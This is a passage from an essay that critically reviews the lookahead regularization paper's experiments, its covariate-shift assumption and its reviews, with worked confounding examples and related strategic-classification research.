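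None of the four reviewers mentioned this. Reviewer 2, who came closest, was "not so impressed by the choice of datasets" but accepted them as a starting point. Reviewer 1 wanted a case study showing that the method encouraged better decisions, and Reviewer 3 was unsure how the experiments related to real settings.

### Diabetes

The diabetes data are closer to the problem the paper began with. They describe 442 patients with ten features each, and the outcome is disease progression a year later. Rosenfeld and colleagues rescaled the outcome to between 0 and 1 and treated two features as mutable, body mass index (BMI) and one labelled s1.

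In the first version, f is linear. The frontier resembles the one for partly mutable wine, with a higher rate and magnitude of improvement and almost no loss of accuracy. The plot's RMSE axis runs only from about 0.166 to 0.174, while average improvement ranges from about 0.05 to 0.30. Lookahead achieves this mainly by increasing the coefficient on s1, though it also adjusts the others. The baseline puts little weight on s1 because s1 adds little to predictive accuracy.

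A gain of 0.30 from changing two features would be very large, nearly a third of the whole range of disease progression. The step size accounts for some of the gain. If the features are measured in standard deviations, with η = 5 every 0.1 added to a coefficient moves every patient by another half a standard deviation.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call s1 a T-cell count, but the *Toy datasets* documentation for the machine learning library scikit-learn lists it as "tc, total serum cholesterol". The abbreviation may have caused the confusion. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_diabetes*, the original documentation is not explicit about what the features mean. But s1 is much more likely to be total cholesterol, because the neighbouring features are LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL.

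Rosenfeld and colleagues write that lowering BMI improves outcomes and that s1 has the reverse relationship, so higher s1 goes with better outcomes in their analysis. With the correction, increasing the coefficient of s1 amounts to advising diabetes patients to raise their total cholesterol. Few doctors would endorse that advice, and the paper's test could not have detected the problem because f* was trained on the same records.

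Total cholesterol can't change by itself, either. If it rises by 10% while HDL stays fixed, the ratio of the two must also rise by 10%. The experiment treats the ratio as immutable, so the simulated patients have combinations of values that no real patient could have. f* still returns an outcome for them because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

These overlapping measurements probably also explain why the improvement reduced accuracy so little, since training can put more weight on one of them and compensate with the others. But the same flexibility applies to f*. If the records don't determine how much s1 matters, many other s1 curves would have fitted about as well as the one in f*, and with a different curve the same advice might have made patients worse.

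In the second version, f is quadratic, so different patients get different advice, and g uses quantile regression. The results appear as two maps of BMI against s1, with arrows from x to x′. The arrows generally lead to better outcomes and to regions where g's intervals are narrower. With quantile regression, a narrow interval mostly means that patients' outcomes vary little there, not that there are many records. Uniformly lowering BMI, as the linear baseline recommends, would also have improved outcomes according to f*. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that nobody could have known this without f*. The maps show that individual advice is possible, but without an improvement rate for either approach, they don't show that it is better.

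### Before trusting a frontier

In practice, a designer choosing a point on the frontier of accuracy against improvement can measure only accuracy. A hospital can compute RMSE on held-out records, but without f* it can't measure how much each value of λ improves outcomes. It would have to choose λ using g's estimates, and the resulting model might lie anywhere along the curve. It is therefore useful to look for the result at a λ chosen without f*, alongside the curve for all values of λ.

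The next step is to check how much the curve depends on one version of f*. Researchers could fit several ground-truth functions of different kinds, keep those that match the records about equally well, and report the improvement under the least favourable. For the diabetes patients, this would show fairly quickly whether the benefit of raising s1 was real or came from the choice of fitted function. Catching a mistake that all the versions share, such as a confounder missing from the records, would require an experiment in which people change the feature.

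It also helps to compare models at the same distance moved, because a model with larger coefficients gets more improvement out of the same η. The scaled baseline in the wine experiment partly does this. A further comparison would let the baseline's users move in the baseline's direction with the step size that is best for f*. In the simulated experiment, that step size is 0.625 for an accurate model and takes everyone exactly to the peak. The average gain is about 1.19, slightly more than lookahead achieved at any of the three step sizes.

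## When the assumptions fail, and how the paper was received

### A hidden cause defeats the penalty

Suppose richer people drink more wine and also have healthier hearts, but the health records omit income. Each extra unit of income adds 3 points to a person's heart health score and goes with one more glass of wine a week, while each weekly glass subtracts 1 point. People who drink one more glass therefore score 3 − 1 = 2 points higher, so a model fitted to the records has a coefficient of +2 for wine, even though the true effect is −1.

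A person with two units of income and two glasses a week has a score of 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. With η = 0.5, they add 0.5 × 2 = 1 glass. The model predicts that this will raise their score by 2, to 6. But their income hasn't changed, so their score falls to 3 × 2 − 3 = 3.

The penalty doesn't prevent this. It depends on the lower end of g's interval at three glasses, and g was trained on the same records, in which people who drink three glasses do score about 6. With thousands of records, the bootstrapped sub-models make nearly the same predictions, and the lower end might be 5.9. The penalty is then zero, because 5.9 is well above the person's present score of 4. More data would only bring the lower end closer to 6. The interval describes people who already drink three glasses, and they are richer than the person who has just started. The confounder therefore violates the covariate shift assumption,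 because three glasses go with lower scores after people act on the model than they did before.

The penalty can even make the advice worse. It pushes people towards features where the lower end of the interval is higher, which here means drinking more wine. If random variation leaves a few people with a shortfall, the penalty favors raising the coefficient above 2 during training, and then everyone drinks more.

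Recording income would help, even if it tracked wine almost perfectly. The sub-models would then divide the benefit between wine and income differently, so their predictions would spread out for a person who drank more on the same income. This would widen the interval, and the penalty would discourage the advice. The method can therefore guard against a cause that is hard to separate from the others, but only if that cause is in the records.

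### People who do something else

The method also depends on its model of how users act. Users who respond more strongly than the designer assumed can overshoot, as they did at η = 3.5 in the simulated experiment. Others may follow just part of the advice, but the penalty evaluates only the complete step.

For example, suppose active people eat more, so that everyone in the records has equal units of exercise and food. Each unit of exercise adds 2.5 points to their health, and each unit of food subtracts 0.5. A model with a coefficient of 1 on both features fits perfectly. With η = 1, a person who follows it adds one unit of each and gains 2 points. There is no penalty, because they end up among people who are well represented in the records. But a person who follows only the easy half of the advice, by eating more, loses 0.5 points.

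Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, give reasons to expect such departures. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological theory which holds that people choosing under risk judge results against a personal reference point and weigh losses more than equal gains. Loan applicants just short of the threshold tend to make a small adjustment, while those far below it usually give up. Lookahead regularization with a linear f assumes that both move the same distance. For classifiers, Lv and colleagues show that overestimating and underestimating manipulation both do harm. A bank that expects too much manipulation sets the threshold too high and rejects good applicants who changed nothing, while a bank that expects too little misjudges applicants who change more than it expected.

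Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, measured the loss of accuracy on data about spammers in a social network. A classifier that ignored people's responses fell from 81% accuracy to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. An algorithm that anticipated responses but assumed the wrong cost of making changes reached about 69% at best, and dropped to 50% as the real costs moved further from the assumed ones. With the right costs, accuracy was about 80%.

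If a designer has only a rough estimate of people's costs, training can minimize the worst error over a range of plausible costs. In a simulation where the estimate was four times too high, this raised accuracy from 74% to 91%. Similarly, a designer using lookahead regularization who is unsure of the step size η could apply the penalty to the worst of several values.

The other remedy is relevant to the impossible cholesterol values in the diabetes experiment. Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated people whose two features could change only together, along a curve. A method that treated the features as free to change separately was 52% accurate, well below the 89% for a method that didn't account for people's responses. Learning the curve from the data first, then keeping the predicted moves close to it during training, raised accuracy to 98%.

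### Advice that leads beyond the records

Even when the model of behaviour is right and there are no hidden causes, g can fail if people end up where there are hardly any records. For example, if the data cover only the rising side of a peak, straight lines fitted to bootstrap samples will probably all keep rising past it.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld created this problem in the same spam data by altering one feature so that having more of it helped within the range of the data and hurt beyond it. They then tested a method that anticipates how people will change their features but ignores the effect on outcomes. It turned 7.2% of cases from good outcomes to bad ones. Its accuracy was 84.0%, but would have been 91.2% if outcomes had stayed the same.

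A low effective sample size can reveal this problem before designers publish f, but neither plentiful records nor an excellent fit rules out a hidden confounder.

### The reviewers on covariate shift

Three of the paper's four NeurIPS reviewers objected to its assumption of covariate shift. Reviewer 4 found it too simplistic. Reviewer 3 called it "quite strong", accepted that nobody could verify it in practice, and asked how sensitive the gains were to violations. Reviewer 1 thought it contradicted the purpose of the method, because better decisions improve outcomes and so probably change p(y|x), which covariate shift treats as fixed.

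Reviewer 1's reasoning is mistaken. In the earlier example of 100 walkers, suppose the 80 who walk little have an average health score of 5 and the 20 who walk a lot have an average of 7, so the overall average is 5.4. If 60 of the 80 start walking a lot and then do as well as those who always did, the overall average rises to 6.6, even though the average for each level of walking hasn't changed.

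But Reviewer 1 also gave an example, predictive policing, that does break the assumption. Suppose a model predicts recorded crime from a neighbourhood's features, and the police send more patrols where the prediction is high. Officers will then record more offences there, even if the neighbourhood's features and underlying crime haven't changed. Retraining on those records would reinforce the error. The example doesn't fit lookahead regularization well, since it is the police who act on the model rather than the residents, but it shows how using a model can change p(y|x).

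Competition can change p(y|x) even if the records contain every relevant fact about each applicant. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that when places are limited, applicants have to outperform one another, so the standard for acceptance rises as they improve. First-time mortgage buyers, one of the original paper's examples, could face the same problem. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend and y measures whether an applicant gets a loan, a better credit profile helps an applicant less once everyone else has improved theirs.

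In the published paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong but defend it as reasonable for many applications, and they cite other research that relies on it. A footnote suggests a weaker assumption, that p(y|x) changes only gradually as people's features change. The designer would compensate by widening the intervals, and the authors leave the details to future work. (The footnote also mentions reducing τ. By itself this would narrow the intervals, so it makes sense only as an admission that the same interval now deserves less confidence.)

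In the wine example, the interval would have to extend about 2 points further down for each added glass before the penalty took effect. Nothing in the records favors 2 over 0.2. Someone has to judge how strong the hidden causes could be, and a doctor may be able to do that roughly.

Reviewer 3's question about sensitivity has a simple answer in this example. If each unit of hidden income adds k points to health, the fitted coefficient is k − 1. A person then changes their drinking by η(k − 1) glasses, the model predicts a gain of η(k − 1)², and the actual change is −η(k − 1). With η = 0.5:

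| Effect of hidden income, k | Fitted coefficient | Change in glasses | Predicted gain | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −2 |

Mild confounding, with k below 1, makes the advice too cautious, though still in the right direction. When k is above 1, the advice does harm, and the predicted gain grows with the harm. A simulation of this would have been easy to add to the paper.

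The paper was accepted despite these objections. After the authors replied, Reviewer 1 was happy with their explanations and suggested adding their ideas about covariate shift as future work, and Reviewer 4 raised the score. Reviewer 2, who had not objected to the assumption, called the paper "generally good work". Reviewer 3, who would have accepted a sensitivity test in a follow-up, added no comment after the reply. Acceptance seems fair because the objective was new and the authors stated its main assumption openly, but the reviewers were right that much depends on that assumption.

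### When covariate shift holds

Miller, Milli and Hardt were working on the causal problem at the same time. Horowitz and Rosenfeld summarize their 2020 result as showing that learning to give people incentives to improve inevitably requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. Lookahead regularization is no exception, because it assumes covariate shift, which supplies the causal answer in advance.

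Horowitz and Rosenfeld work out when that assumption holds. They divide the recorded features into those that affect the outcome and those that only correlate with it through unrecorded causes. If a model uses only features that affect the outcome, and those features are independent of the unrecorded causes, covariate shift holds whichever model the designer publishes. In the example above, wine meets the first condition because it affects the heart, but fails the second because drinking depends on income.

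For models that use every kind of feature, they derive a factor that measures how far the data depart from covariate shift. Calculating it requires the distribution of the unrecorded causes, so a designer can't use it as a routine check. It is more practical to leave a doubtful mutable feature, such as wine drinking, out of f. The model may lose some accuracy, but it will no longer encourage people to change that feature.

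### Learning from risky moves, and the cost of effort

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method aims for accuracy over several rounds of publishing and retraining. In one version, they reward the model for moving people into sparsely observed regions, where outcomes are the most informative for later rounds, and reduce this reward over time. Lookahead regularization instead steers people away from such regions. Moving people into them suits a bank that retrains, because it can learn from a bad round. Steering people away suits a patient who consults a calculator once, because the patient would bear a bad result without benefiting from later rounds.

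They tested both versions on card fraud data with simulated responses over ten rounds:

| Training method | Accuracy | Cases that changed features | Net share of outcomes improved | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people's responses | 66.7% | 19.8% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| Anticipates changes in features | 78.4% | 45.9% | 0.8% | −0.16 |
| Also anticipates changes in outcomes | 86.6% | 58.9% | 10.2% | −0.48 |
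| Also rewards moves into sparse regions | 87.8% | 60.1% | 12.2% | −0.65 |

Welfare here is the average benefit people get from the model's verdict, minus what they spend on changing their features. Verdicts count as +1 or −1, as in the earlier bank example, so someone who spends 1.9 to get a favourable verdict ends up with 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, barely better than the −1 they would get by doing nothing. Accuracy and outcomes can therefore both improve while welfare falls.

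The size of the effect means little outside the simulation. The records are anonymized card transactions, and an outcome improves when a fraudulent transaction becomes genuine, which a cardholder can hardly bring about. But the same conflict could arise with lookahead regularization, whose objective also leaves out the effort people must make. A designer could subtract an estimate of that effort from each person's expected improvement, if the two were in comparable units.

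Rosenfeld and Xu generalize the concern, arguing that welfare should become a core criterion in machine learning. They define welfare as the average of w(x) · u, where u is what a person gains from a policy and w(x) is the weight society gives that person. Lookahead regularization weights everyone equally, which is also a choice, though the paper does not discuss it. A shortfall of 0.1 adds the same penalty for a gravely ill patient as for a healthy one. A hospital that wanted to protect its sickest patients could multiply each person's penalty by a suitable w(x).

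### Later influence

In their preprint, Rosenfeld and colleagues hoped to inspire more research on predictive models that takes their effects on people into account. Such research has flourished, but little of it builds on lookahead regularization. Levanon and Rosenfeld cite the paper once in their 2021 work, in a list of studies on causality and outcomes, and once in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), among topics outside their scope. Lv and colleagues list it under performative prediction, which they describe as involving repeated deployment, although Rosenfeld and colleagues had stressed that they were studying one-time interactions. Rosenfeld's papers with Horowitz and with Xu do not cite it, though both discuss research on helping people improve. Judging by these papers, uptake was modest, though a full citation count might turn up more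 substantial uses.

The idea of choosing among similarly accurate models reappeared in a 2021 paper by Levanon and Rosenfeld, which uses penalties to favour models that are better for users. One penalty raises people's expected utility, another reduces the burden on good applicants of being recognized as good, and a third promotes recourse, the ability of a rejected person to reverse the decision through reasonable action. On credit card data, mild penalties brought large gains on all three measures with little or no loss of accuracy. However, these penalties concern the model's decisions, and Levanon and Rosenfeld leave real outcomes to future work.

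*Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) describes research on recourse that looks for actions with a high probability of reversing a decision when causal knowledge is limited. This resembles the role of τ in lookahead regularization, but reversing a decision is a different goal from improving an outcome, since an applicant can get a loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

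Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) favor similar caution in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, which does not cite lookahead regularization. They study classifiers when people can truly improve by a limited amount. Suppose a job requires a test score of 60 and applicants can raise their real ability by up to 5 points. An employer who sets the bar anywhere from 60 to 65 makes no mistakes, because everyone who reaches it is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can reach it. A bar of 57 would encourage some applicants to improve only to a score that is still too low.

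They also prove a kind of guarantee that lookahead regularization lacks. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bar is set at the lowest qualified score in the records, about 60 records are enough to keep the error below 5% with 95% confidence. If people can also improve their scores by 0.05, the error falls to zero. But the guarantees depend on the structure of the problem. In one of their examples, a single unacceptable value is hidden inside the acceptable range, and people who can move anywhere may all move to it. No amount of data can then guarantee an expected error below 25%.

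This line of research is still active. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) extends the theory to learners that may publish any rule, and *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes the 25% result.

In experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one, Attias and colleagues found that cautious classifiers often made more errors at first, but that these errors fell quickly as people improved, sometimes to zero. To decide who had really improved, they fitted decision trees to each full dataset and treated the trees' predictions as the truth. Their test therefore can't account for causes missing from the data, and neither can the one based on f*.
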